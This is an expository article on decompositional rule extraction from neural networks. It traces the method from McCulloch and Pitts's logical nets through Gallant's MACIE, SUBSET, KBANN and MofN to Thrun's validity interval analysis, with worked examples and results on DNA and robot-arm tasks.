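# Extracting Propositional Formulas from Trained Neural Networks, Unit by Unit

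## Neurons as logical formulas: the idea of 1943 and the terms it needs

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into logical rules that a person can read. A network learns from examples by adjusting numbers, and after training it may hold thousands of them but no statement of why it classifies one patient as ill and another as healthy. A doctor can check a rule such as "if fever and no rash, then influenza" against experience and object to it. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first extraction method to 1988. Its review of 89 papers, many from the 1990s, found that most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

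Some of these methods translate each unit (artificial neuron) into a small formula built from AND, OR and NOT, then substitute the small formulas into one another until one formula links the network's inputs to its output. The idea is older than trained networks. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not. Its activity at a given moment can therefore stand for a proposition, which is either true or false, and the activity of a net of cells can stand for a formula.

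### Propositional logic

A propositional variable stands for a statement that is true or false, such as "the patient has a fever". It takes the value 1 for true and 0 for false. NOT x, the negation of x, has the opposite value. The formula x AND y is true when both variables are true, and x OR y is true when at least one of them is. A literal is a variable or its negation.

A truth table lists the value of a formula for every combination of values of its variables. With n variables the table has 2ⁿ rows, and each row can end in 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different tables. Each table defines one Boolean function, so there are 16 Boolean functions of two variables, 256 of three and 65,536 of four.

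Anyone with a truth table can turn it into a formula mechanically. Take the "majority" function of three variables, which is true when at least two of them are. Four of its eight rows end in 1. For each of those rows, write the AND of the literals that are true in it (the row 1, 1, 0 gives x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃), and join the four results with OR. The outcome is a disjunctive normal form, or DNF, meaning an OR of ANDs of literals. It simplifies to

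(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃).

A DNF is equivalent to a list of if-then rules with the same conclusion. Here there are three rules: if x₁ and x₂, then yes; if x₁ and x₃, then yes; if x₂ and x₃, then yes. The recipe works for every table, though a table with no 1s gives the constant "false".

### The unit

A unit receives inputs x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a constant, the bias b:

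s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The unit then applies an activation function to s to produce its output. In a feedforward network, units are arranged in layers, and signals travel only forward, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Four activation functions matter for extraction, and they differ in which outputs they can produce.

| Activation | Output | s = −1 | s = 0.3 | s = 2 |
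|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if s ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| ReLU | max(0, s) | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Clipped, written σ(s) | min(1, max(0, s)) | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Only the threshold unit always gives a truth value. Textbooks usually describe it with a threshold θ instead of a bias b, so the unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches θ. The two descriptions agree if b = −θ, as Rojas (1996) explains in *Threshold Logic*.

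With two inputs, both of weight 1, the choice of threshold decides which connective the unit computes.

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | θ = 2 (AND) | θ = 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A unit can compute NOT with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0. Input 0 gives the sum 0, which reaches the threshold, so the output is 1; input 1 gives −1, so the output is 0. The negative weight is essential because the output of NOT switches from 1 to 0 when its input switches from 0 to 1. Rojas proves that units without inhibitory inputs compute only monotone functions, in which this cannot happen.

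With n inputs of weight 1, threshold n gives the AND of all of them and threshold 1 gives the OR. Thresholds in between give neither. The simplest example is three inputs with threshold 2, which gives the majority function. This is an M-of-N rule, a condition that holds when at least M of N listed literals are true.

Unequal weights make a unit harder to read by eye. One of the units in Rojas outputs 1 when 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.3x₃ ≥ 0.7. This unit computes x₂ AND x₃, because x₂ and x₃ together reach 0.7, while x₁ with x₂ reaches only 0.6 and x₁ with x₃ only 0.5. The formula makes it clear that x₁ has no influence on the output, which is hard to see from the weights because all three are positive.

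### The nets of McCulloch and Pitts

Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* traces the circumstances that brought together Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician. In their model, neurons are simple threshold units that either fire or stay silent. A neuron fires only if at least a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active and none of its inhibitory synapses are. A signal takes one time step to cross a synapse, and the structure of the net never changes.

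McCulloch and Pitts's first theorem covers every net without circles, meaning nets in which no chain of neurons leads back to its own start. A neuron in such a net fires at time t exactly when, at time t − 1, none of its inhibitory inputs fired and all the inputs fired in at least one set of excitatory synapses large enough to pass its threshold. Written as a formula, this condition is an OR over all such sets, with an AND within each set, combined by AND with the negation of every inhibitory input. McCulloch and Pitts write such a formula for every neuron that receives signals from others. They then repeatedly replace each neuron named in a formula with that neuron's own formula until only the net's outermost inputs remain. This process must end because the net has no circles.

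A second theorem runs the other way, from formulas to nets, and the paper illustrates it with an illusion of touch. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat; if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. Let H and C be the receptors for heat and cold. Four further neurons reproduce the illusion:

- A fires if C fired one step earlier.
- B fires if A fired one step earlier and C did not.
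- "Feels heat" fires if H or B fired one step earlier.
- "Feels cold" fires if A and C both fired one step earlier.

Substitution eliminates the intermediate neurons A and B. B fires at time t if C fired at t − 2 and was silent at t − 1. "Feels heat" therefore fires at t if H fired at t − 1, or if C fired at t − 3 and was silent at t − 2. "Feels cold" fires at t if C fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. The formulas for "feels heat" and "feels cold" now depend only on the skin receptors. Decompositional extraction eliminates the intermediate neurons of a trained network in the same way, but without time steps.

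Not every formula has such a net. McCulloch and Pitts require thresholds above zero, so a net does not fire when none of its inputs fire. By their third theorem, a formula therefore qualifies only if it is false when all its variables are false, as "x₁ AND NOT x₂" is and "NOT x" is not. The textbook NOT unit can compute "NOT x" because its threshold is 0. The absolute veto of an inhibitory synapse is also unnecessary. The paper proves that inhibition that only raises the threshold, much as a negative weight does, leads to the same formulas, though perhaps with different delays.

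The builder of these nets already knew the formula, so there was no need to extract it. Rojas points out that the nets have no free parameters to adjust, and that numerical weights were introduced with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, in which a learning algorithm sets them. Because the algorithm chooses the weights, nobody knows the formula in advance.

### Two questions about one unit

The best-known fact about single threshold units is that none can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose one did, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so θ > 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ. But (1, 1) must give 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ < θ, a contradiction.

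Geometrically, the four input combinations are the corners of a square. A threshold unit corresponds to a straight line in the plane, and it outputs 1 on one side of the line and 0 on the other. No straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. A Boolean function is linearly separable if a line (a plane for three inputs, a hyperplane for more) separates the inputs where the function is 1 from those where it is 0. Single threshold units compute exactly these functions.

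Such functions quickly become rare as the number of variables grows. According to Rojas, they make up 14 of the 16 functions of two variables (all but XOR and its negation), 104 of the 256 functions of three variables, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four variables, less than 3 percent. In 1996 there was no formula for the number of linearly separable functions of n variables. Xie (2026), in *Boolean Threshold Functions, Neuron Capacity, and Memory Retrieval*, proved that the number approaches 2 · C(2ⁿ − 1, n) as n grows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The paper also records a proof, found by a large language model, of a weaker form of this result. Singling out one threshold function of n inputs therefore takes roughly n² bits, and somewhat fewer in practice, compared with 2ⁿ bits for an arbitrary Boolean function. For 20 inputs, that is a few hundred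 bits compared with more than a million.

These results can be used to determine whether a single unit can compute a given formula. Usually it cannot, and more units are needed. Rojas shows that two layers are always enough. The first layer has one unit for each row of the truth table whose output is 1, and the second layer is a single OR unit that combines their outputs.

Extraction works in the opposite direction, starting with a unit and its weights and looking for the formula that matches it. For a threshold unit whose inputs are all 0 or 1, such a formula always exists. The unit gives a definite output on each of the 2ⁿ combinations of its n inputs, so it has a truth table, and every truth table has a DNF. This holds even though a single threshold unit with two inputs cannot compute XOR. An extractor has to find XOR in the way several such units combine.

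### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic extraction

A small network for XOR shows how that works. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output unit, all threshold units with θ = 1. In h₁, x₁ has weight 1 and x₂ has weight −1. In h₂, these weights are reversed. In the output unit, h₁ and h₂ both have weight 1. Decompositional extraction has two steps.

1. Translate each unit by itself. The sum in h₁ reaches 1 only for the input (1, 0), so h₁ = x₁ AND NOT x₂. Likewise h₂ = NOT x₁ AND x₂. The output is h₁ OR h₂.
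2. Substitute. The output is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂), which is XOR.

The substitution is valid because h₁ and h₂ output only 0 or 1. If h₁ could output 0.6, the formula "h₁ OR h₂" would have no meaning in ordinary logic. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore list discrete values for hidden and output units after training as an assumption of decompositional methods. Networks with sigmoid or ReLU units, which are among the most popular activation functions, do not meet this assumption by themselves.

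The word "decompositional" comes from a classification that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) introduced in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Later surveys mostly kept this classification, and *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) refined it. It sorts methods along five dimensions: the kind of rule they produce, how far they look inside the network (called "translucency"), whether they require a special architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and the computing effort. Most later authors mainly use translucency, which has three classes.

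Decompositional methods analyze every hidden and output unit, while pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. A standard pedagogical example is TREPAN, an algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, which feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and builds a decision tree that imitates them. This approach works on any kind of network, and Craven and Shavlik found that it scales well to large ones, but it describes only the function that the network computes. McCulloch and Pitts had already noted that indefinitely many different nets realize any given formula, so a description of the outputs does not determine what the individual units do.

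Eclectic methods lie in between, since they examine the units but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. The border is not sharp. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, classifies an M-of-N method by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik as eclectic. But according to Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, that method yields about one rule for each unit, which makes it decompositional by El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definition. It is more useful to ask whether a method translates single units than how it is labeled.

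### Fidelity and exactness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. If a network has learned a mistake, faithful rules will repeat it, as they should when the goal is to understand the network.

If someone translates the majority unit of three inputs as "x₁ AND x₂", the formula and the unit disagree on (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and agree on the other six combinations, so the fidelity over all inputs is 75 percent. But if neither of those two combinations occurs in the data, the measured fidelity is 100 percent even though the formula is wrong. An exact translation agrees with the network on every possible input, which a test set can seldom establish. A network with 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so testing 1,000 of them covers less than a tenth of a percent.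 For larger networks, exactness has to be proved from how the method works.

The decompositional approach has an advantage in principle. If each unit's formula matches its unit exactly, substituting the formulas into one another gives a formula that matches the network exactly, so no testing is necessary. If the formulas are only approximate, the combined formula may not match the network. For example, if each of 100 formulas is wrong on a different 1 percent of the inputs, then for every input, one of the formulas is wrong. Some of these errors may not affect the output, but the method doesn't ensure this.

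The statement that a unit "cannot be written exactly" as a formula can mean four things, which call for different remedies. First, the chosen logic may have no formula with the unit's values. A language with only AND and OR, for instance, has no formula for a NOT unit, and a many-valued logic such as Łukasiewicz's, whose truth values run from 0 to 1, also has limits. Second, the unit may have no read-once formula, meaning one in which each variable appears at most once. The majority unit has none, and *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) describes the smallest threshold functions that lack one. Third, a formula may exist but be too long to compute or read, since, as Shavlik observed of the earliest algorithms, the number of rules for one unit can grow exponentially. Fourth, the unit's output may lie between true and false, like the 0.57 of the sigmoid unit above, so a formula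 of ordinary logic can match it only after someone decides how to round it.

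## Searching a unit's weights for rules, 1988 to 1993

In the 1980s, builders of expert systems (programs that reason with if-then rules) had to get their rules from human experts, which was slow and expensive, and for some problems no expert existed. A network could learn from examples instead, but its answers came with no explanation. Early studies of what networks represent internally each applied to one domain. Baron explains in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that researchers therefore turned to a more general form of knowledge, such as the rules of an expert system.

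### Gallant's connectionist expert systems

One response was to keep the expert system and replace its rules with a trained network. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, a program that reads a network's weights from a table of integers. An input is 1 if true and −1 if false, and the user may leave some inputs unknown. MACIE draws the conclusions it can from the known inputs and asks for missing inputs that could settle the rest. It justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, although the table contains none.

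A small example has three inputs, V1 to V3, and three possible conclusions, G1 to G3. The conclusion with the largest sum wins. So far the user has entered only that V2 is true.

| | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. The weights of V1 in these two rows differ by 1, and so do the weights of V3, so the unknown inputs can narrow the gap by at most 2. MACIE can therefore rule out G2 without either value. G1 could still win, so the program requests the value of V3. G1 wins if V3 is true and G3 wins if it is false, whatever the value of V1.

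Repeating this arithmetic for all eight combinations of inputs gives three rules for the network: if V3, then G1; if V2 and not V3, then G3; if neither V2 nor V3, then G2. V1 never changes the result, even though all its weights are nonzero.

Gallant tried the method on an invented lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. The network scored about 810 out of 1,000 on noisy cases, compared with 513 for always choosing the most frequent diagnosis. It could also diagnose a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges read normal but the other readings fitted the fault, a case the obvious handwritten rule would miss. Gallant's 1988 article, which Alpaslan and Tolun quote in *connectionist expert system* (1994), reports tests on many artificial problems and several medical and economic ones.

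### Four inputs, four rules

Gallant's test of whether the unknown inputs can still change the result can also find rules for a single threshold unit. For example, suppose a unit has weights 6.2, 5.9 and 6.1 on inputs A, B and C, weight −6 on D, and threshold 11, and each input is 0 or 1. A set of literals gives a rule if it guarantees a weighted sum of at least 11 whatever values the other inputs take. The sum is lowest when the other inputs with positive weights are 0 and those with negative weights are 1.

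Suppose A and B are true and nothing else is known. In the worst case C is 0 and D is 1, so the sum is 6.2 + 5.9 − 6 = 6.1, which is too low to turn the unit on. If D is known to be false, the sum is at least 12.1, so "if A and B and not D, then the unit is on" is a valid rule.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) use the name SUBSET for the procedure that tests all such sets. Its simplest form tests single literals first, then larger sets.

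| Literals known to be true | Lowest possible sum | Switches the unit on? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.2 or less | No |
| Any two | 6.3 or less | No |
| A, B, not-D | 12.1 | Yes |
| A, C, not-D | 12.3 | Yes |
| B, C, not-D | 12.0 | Yes |
| A, B, C | 12.2 | Yes |
| A, B, C, not-D | 18.2 | Yes, but redundant |

SUBSET deletes the last set because the shorter rules already cover it. The four remaining rules translate the unit exactly, since they hold for the five of the 16 input combinations that switch the unit on and for no others.

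The search never tries "not A", because a false A can only lower the sum. Each literal is either in the set or out of it, which leaves 16 sets to test. If each input could also appear negated, there would be 81. But the number of sets still doubles with every additional input, so all practical versions stop the search early and can miss rules. A search of this unit that stopped at two literals would find no rules, and the unit would appear to be always off.

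Saito and Nakano faced this problem in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model* (1988). PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was a name for neural network models at the time. According to Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, they limited the number of positive and negative conditions per rule and allowed only conditions that occurred in the training set, among other restrictions. Towell and Shavlik report that even with at most four conditions per rule, they obtained more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. These rules linked inputs directly to outputs. Saito and Nakano derived them from the network's input-output behavior because they had no names for the hidden units.

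*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced the KT algorithm (short for Knowledgetron), which works on individual units. KT limits the depth of its search and uses the weights to narrow it. It also finds disconfirming rules, which guarantee that a conclusion does not hold. The unit above has six, because any two of not-A, not-B, not-C and D keep the sum at 6.3 or less. Fu successfully tested KT on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, with infrared sensors.

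Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, later proved that an interpretation algorithm is sound, meaning that the rules it produces are true of the network. A sound search may still miss rules if it stops early.

Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead of their length. In one of their problems, the rules had so many conditions that any safe limit on length could have required testing more than 100,000 sets. Their version of SUBSET first looks for sets of positive weights that exceed the threshold. For each one, it looks for sets of negative weights that could bring the sum back below the threshold. In the example, A and B exceed the threshold by 1.1, and D subtracts 6, so the rule needs "not D". A, B and C together exceed it by 7.2, more than D subtracts, so that rule does not mention D.

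Together, the four rules in the example are equivalent to the single condition that at least 3 of {A, B, C, not-D} are true. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's lists often contained M-of-N rules written out as several separate rules like these, and designed their next algorithm to look for M-of-N rules directly.

### KBANN: starting the network from rules

That algorithm relies on networks whose hidden units have names. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) explain how their program KBANN builds such a network from rules that are only approximately correct. Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. The rules may contain AND, OR and NOT but no circular definitions.

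A unit for an AND rule has weight ω on each positive condition and −ω on each negated one. With P positive conditions, its threshold is (P − ½)ω. A unit for an OR has the same weights and the threshold ω/2. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4. For the rule "A if B and C and D and not E", the weights are 4, 4, 4 and −4 and the threshold is 10. When all four conditions hold, the sum is 12, and a sigmoid unit outputs 0.88. When exactly one fails, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.12.

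Two rules with the same conclusion need additional units. Suppose Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven were connected directly to Y, a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 could also activate Y. KBANN gives each rule its own unit and connects these units to Y, which acts as an OR.

KBANN then adds inputs that the rules do not mention but an expert considers relevant. It also adds links of weight zero between neighboring layers and makes tiny random changes to all the weights. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation, the standard training method, then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. Many units in a KBANN network start with outputs close to 0 or 1, and with the usual error measure, backpropagation barely changes the weights of such units even when their outputs are wrong.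 Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy instead, which shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

A hidden unit in a randomly initialized network has no meaning before training, so someone has to guess its meaning afterwards. In a KBANN network, a hidden unit starts as a named conclusion, and an extracted rule can use that name as long as training has not changed what the unit represents. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that these meanings were usually quite stable. The exception they describe occurs when the initial rules lack a necessary concept. Training then modifies existing units to compensate, and their names become misleading.

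M-of-N rules arise easily from this starting point. With ω = 6, KBANN would translate "A and B and C and not D" into a unit with weights 6, 6, 6 and −6 and a threshold of 15. The unit in the SUBSET example has nearly these weights but a threshold of 11. The lower threshold changes the requirement from all four conditions to at least three of the four. Written as if-then rules, the new requirement takes four rules instead of one.

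### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, introduce their algorithm as NofM; they later called it MofN. It has six steps and treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. In their example, unit Z has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights of A, C and F are close to 6, and the other four are close to 1.

1. Cluster the weights. The algorithm starts with each weight in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, until no two are closer than 0.25. For Z, this gives the groups {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
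2. Replace each weight by the average of its group, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove groups that never matter. The four small weights add up to only 4.4. With one large input, they raise the sum to 10.5 at most, which is below the threshold, and two large inputs reach 12.2 without them. The small group can therefore go. If such arithmetic does not settle the matter, the algorithm sets the group's input to zero on each training example and keeps the group only if this switches the unit on or off in at least one case.
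4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit is on. During this step, a steeper sigmoid makes the units behave more like threshold units.
5. Write each unit as a weighted rule. Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule by finding the combinations that exceed the threshold. For Z, the result is "2 of {A, C, F}".

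A unit with several remaining groups may need several rules. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has four inputs of weight 5.1, three of weight 3.5 and a threshold of 10. It is on if two of the first group are true, if one of the first and two of the second are true, or if all three of the second are true. If simplifying the weighted rule would take more than five rules, MofN leaves it as it is.

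For Z, removing the small weights changes nothing. But if the threshold were 10.4 instead of 10.9, one large input and all four small ones would switch the unit on, and removing the small weights would introduce an error. The test on training examples would detect the error only if the training set included such a case. Averaging can also introduce errors. If two inputs have weights 6.1 and 5.9 and the threshold is 6, only the first can switch the unit on by itself. After averaging, both inputs have the same weight, so no threshold can separate them.

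Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that there is no limit on how the rules can differ from the network, unless the rules copy each unit with all its links. They attribute most of these differences to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules leave out. MofN therefore lacks the exactness of a complete SUBSET search, but its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit instead of exponentially.

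### Promoters and splice junctions

The main tests used DNA sequences, written as strings of the letters A, G, C and T. Promoters are short sequences that precede genes and to which the protein RNA polymerase binds. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. With four input units per letter, the network had 228 inputs. The initial rules came from the biological literature and required particular letters in two regions, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene, as well as a suitable "conformation", or twist, of the DNA. These rules were so strict that they recognized none of the promoters, so they classified only 50 percent of the sequences correctly.

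Splice junctions are the points where a cell cuts out unneeded DNA while making a protein. The task was to decide whether the middle of a 60-letter sequence was the start of an unneeded stretch, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik randomly chose 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples. The initial rules classified 61 percent of the examples correctly.

They tested each method with ten runs of tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Besides SUBSET, they compared MofN with three methods that involve no neural network. EITHER revises the initial rules directly, C4.5 learns decision trees from the examples alone and converts them into rules, and LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the initial rules as additional inputs. The results for EITHER came from an earlier thesis and covered only promoters, because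 EITHER could not handle the negations in the splice-junction rules.

On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those of all four other methods and did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, even though C4.5 used neither a network nor initial rules. SUBSET was much less accurate.

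Towell and Shavlik suggest that M-of-N rules may suit promoters because several hydrogen bonds can form between the protein and the DNA, and the promoter can work if enough of them form. They also note that both problems had initial rules that were too strict, and that KBANN works slightly better with such rules.

SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. Before simplification, MofN produced fewer rules than the initial sets contained, and about as many conditions. It extracted nine rules from a promoter network of about 3,000 links that had been trained on all the examples. One initial rule required the six letters CTTGAC at fixed positions. An extracted rule leaves the second position free and requires any three of the other five letters at their original positions. The trained network also made no use of the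 conformation rules. EITHER dropped them too, and LINUS seldom used them, so the result probably reflects the data rather than something peculiar to MofN.

Five of the nine rules still contained numerical weights. One adds 4.0 for each matching letter in one pattern and 1.5 for each in a second, subtracts 1.5 for each in a third, and compares the total with 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network. A rule with weights would usually be much longer if written as a DNF.

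They also measured fidelity, although only on the training examples.

| Agreement with the network | SUBSET, promoters | MofN, promoters | SUBSET, splice junctions | MofN, splice junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| When the network was right | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% |
| When the network was wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

Although the overall figures are high, the rules seldom reproduced the network's mistakes. The bottom row is based on few cases, because networks make few mistakes on their own training examples. But someone using the rules to find where a network goes wrong would have missed most of these errors.

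Such disagreement can improve accuracy. In early tests, the MofN rules classified new examples better than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. Clustering and removing weights discards some of these features. When they changed the training method to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the rules' advantage on promoters disappeared. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He distinguishes extraction *for* neural networks, which should describe the network, from extraction *using* neural networks, which should give good rules for the data.

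Because nobody knew the correct rules for DNA, Towell and Shavlik also used two artificial problems, the MONKS problems, with only 432 possible inputs, few enough to check the rules on every one. The harder problem asks whether exactly two of six conditions hold. As a DNF, the answer takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but it can also be written as "at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3 of the six". As with XOR, no single threshold unit can compute it.

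They deliberately corrupted the correct rules, built networks from the results, and increased the number of training examples until the network and the rules extracted by MofN and SUBSET classified all 432 inputs correctly. In all but one of the plotted cases, MofN needed fewer examples than the network. Whenever MofN learned the harder problem, it recovered exactly the correct rules. SUBSET did well occasionally, but in one case it failed completely on the easier problem, which the network had reliably learned from half the inputs.

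The starting rules could also hinder learning. In seven of 15 corruptions of the harder problem, the network could not learn its training examples, so these cases are missing from the comparison. A randomly initialized network learned the same problem reliably from 47 percent of the inputs.

### Hidden units that did not start as rules

MofN assumes that every unit's activation is close to 0 or 1 and that the network starts from rules. Towell and Shavlik write that randomly configured networks violate its assumptions. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) tested an intermediate case. The initial splice-junction rules lacked some necessary concepts, so the researchers added five hidden units with random weights close to zero. Each added unit took input from a stretch of 20 letters and fed into only one output unit, which made it easier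 to interpret.

These units had no names, so the extracted rules identified them by the stretch of DNA they covered. The rules also contained many double negatives, because the signs of a random unit's weights are arbitrary. Reversing the signs of its bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, and adjusting the next unit's bias to match, leaves the network's answers unchanged. Towell and colleagues reversed the units with negative biases before extraction.

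The added units improved the accuracy of both the networks and the rules, and on new examples the rules were slightly more accurate than the networks. In a typical set of rules for the added units, 14 of the 20 conditions reappeared in at least six of the nine other cross-validation runs, so they were unlikely to be accidents of one training set. They only added evidence to the conclusions of the original rules and could not identify a splice junction by themselves.

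The outputs of the added units were also less reliably close to 0 or 1. Units that started from rules almost always satisfied this assumption after training, but some of the added ones did not, and a threshold unit approximated those poorly. To extract rules from them, Towell and colleagues sometimes had to change the training itself, making the sigmoid of these units progressively steeper. A sum that exceeds the threshold by 0.3 gives an output of 0.57 with the standard sigmoid, 0.82 with one five times as steep, and 0.998 with one 20 times as steep.

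## Hidden units that are neither on nor off, 1995 to 2001

Steepening the sigmoid during training helps only people who control the training. In the 1990s, most people who wanted to extract rules already had a trained network with ordinary sigmoid units. Someone who treats these units as simply on or off can translate each one correctly and still get the wrong formula for the network.

Suppose a unit turns on when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.5. If h₁ and h₂ are always 0 or 1, the unit computes AND. But if both are 0.7, which would normally count as on, the sum is 1.4 and the unit stays off. Similarly, a unit that turns on when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5 computes OR for inputs of 0 or 1, but it also turns on when both inputs are 0.3, which would normally count as off.

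Such discrepancies can grow from layer to layer. For example, sigmoid units might combine eight true inputs in pairs until one value is left. Each unit has the weights KBANN uses for an AND of two conditions, 4 and 4, with a threshold of 6. On its own, each unit approximates AND well.

| Layer | Units | Weighted sum minus threshold | Output of each unit | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
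| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 1 |

The last output is below 0.5, so the network's answer is no, but the combined formula gives yes. The translations are correct for inputs of 0 and 1, but only the first layer receives such inputs. If all the weights were 8 and the thresholds 12, the outputs would settle near 0.97 and the formula would be correct. Whether the two-step method works therefore depends on how large the weights happen to be after training.

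### Reasoning with intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun warned that errors from approximate extraction can accumulate in deep networks. His alternative, validity interval analysis, assigns each unit an interval in which its output must lie, which is [0, 1] if nothing is known about the unit. The analysis shrinks these intervals by removing values that are incompatible with the other units' intervals.

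It works on two neighboring layers at a time.

1. Turn each interval for a receiving unit's output into an interval for its weighted sum. This is possible because the sigmoid always rises, so each output belongs to exactly one sum. The conditions on the sending units are now linear inequalities.
2. Find the smallest and largest sums that each receiving unit can still have, and tighten its interval accordingly. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under linear inequalities, does this.
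3. Do the same for the output of each sending unit.
4. Go through all the layers repeatedly. The process converges because intervals can shrink but never grow.

To prove a rule, Thrun assumes it is false and looks for a contradiction. Take the AND unit above and the rule "if h₁ and h₂ are both at least 0.8, then the output is above 0.5". If the output were 0.5 or less, h₁ + h₂ would be at most 1.5. But two values of at least 0.8 add up to at least 1.6, so the rule is correct. With 0.5 in place of 0.8, there is no contradiction and the rule is false, because h₁ = h₂ = 0.7 meets its conditions while the output is 0.5 or less.

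A proof of this kind covers every input in the region that the rule describes, even if there are infinitely many. But if the analysis finds no contradiction, the rule may still be true. Thrun attributes this to linear programming treating the layers separately, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. For example, three hidden units might respond to three different corners of a square, so that no input switches on more than one of them. Each unit's interval runs from about 0 to about 1, and the intervals don't show that the units exclude one another. The analysis therefore cannot prove that an output unit requiring two of them will never come on.

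The analysis checks rules but does not generate them, so Thrun describes two ways to find candidates. One starts from a single example, whose class the analysis confirms trivially, and widens the range of each input as long as the proof still succeeds. The other starts with the rule "everything belongs to the class" and splits each rule that the analysis cannot prove into narrower ones. Thrun adds that a decision tree learned from the same data could also supply candidates.

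The main test used a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. A network with five hidden units learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. Thrun wanted rules that separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table, and used the method that starts from single examples. One example led to the rule that a position is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. This rule kept only two of the ten original bounds on the angles and covered 17.1 percent of all configurations. Near the border between safe and unsafe positions, however, the rules were narrow, and each additional rule contributed less.

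| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

No finite number of such rules would cover everything, because each describes a box and the border is curved. The rules are also proven only for the network, so if the network is wrong about where the tip of the arm is, a proven rule can classify a collision as safe.

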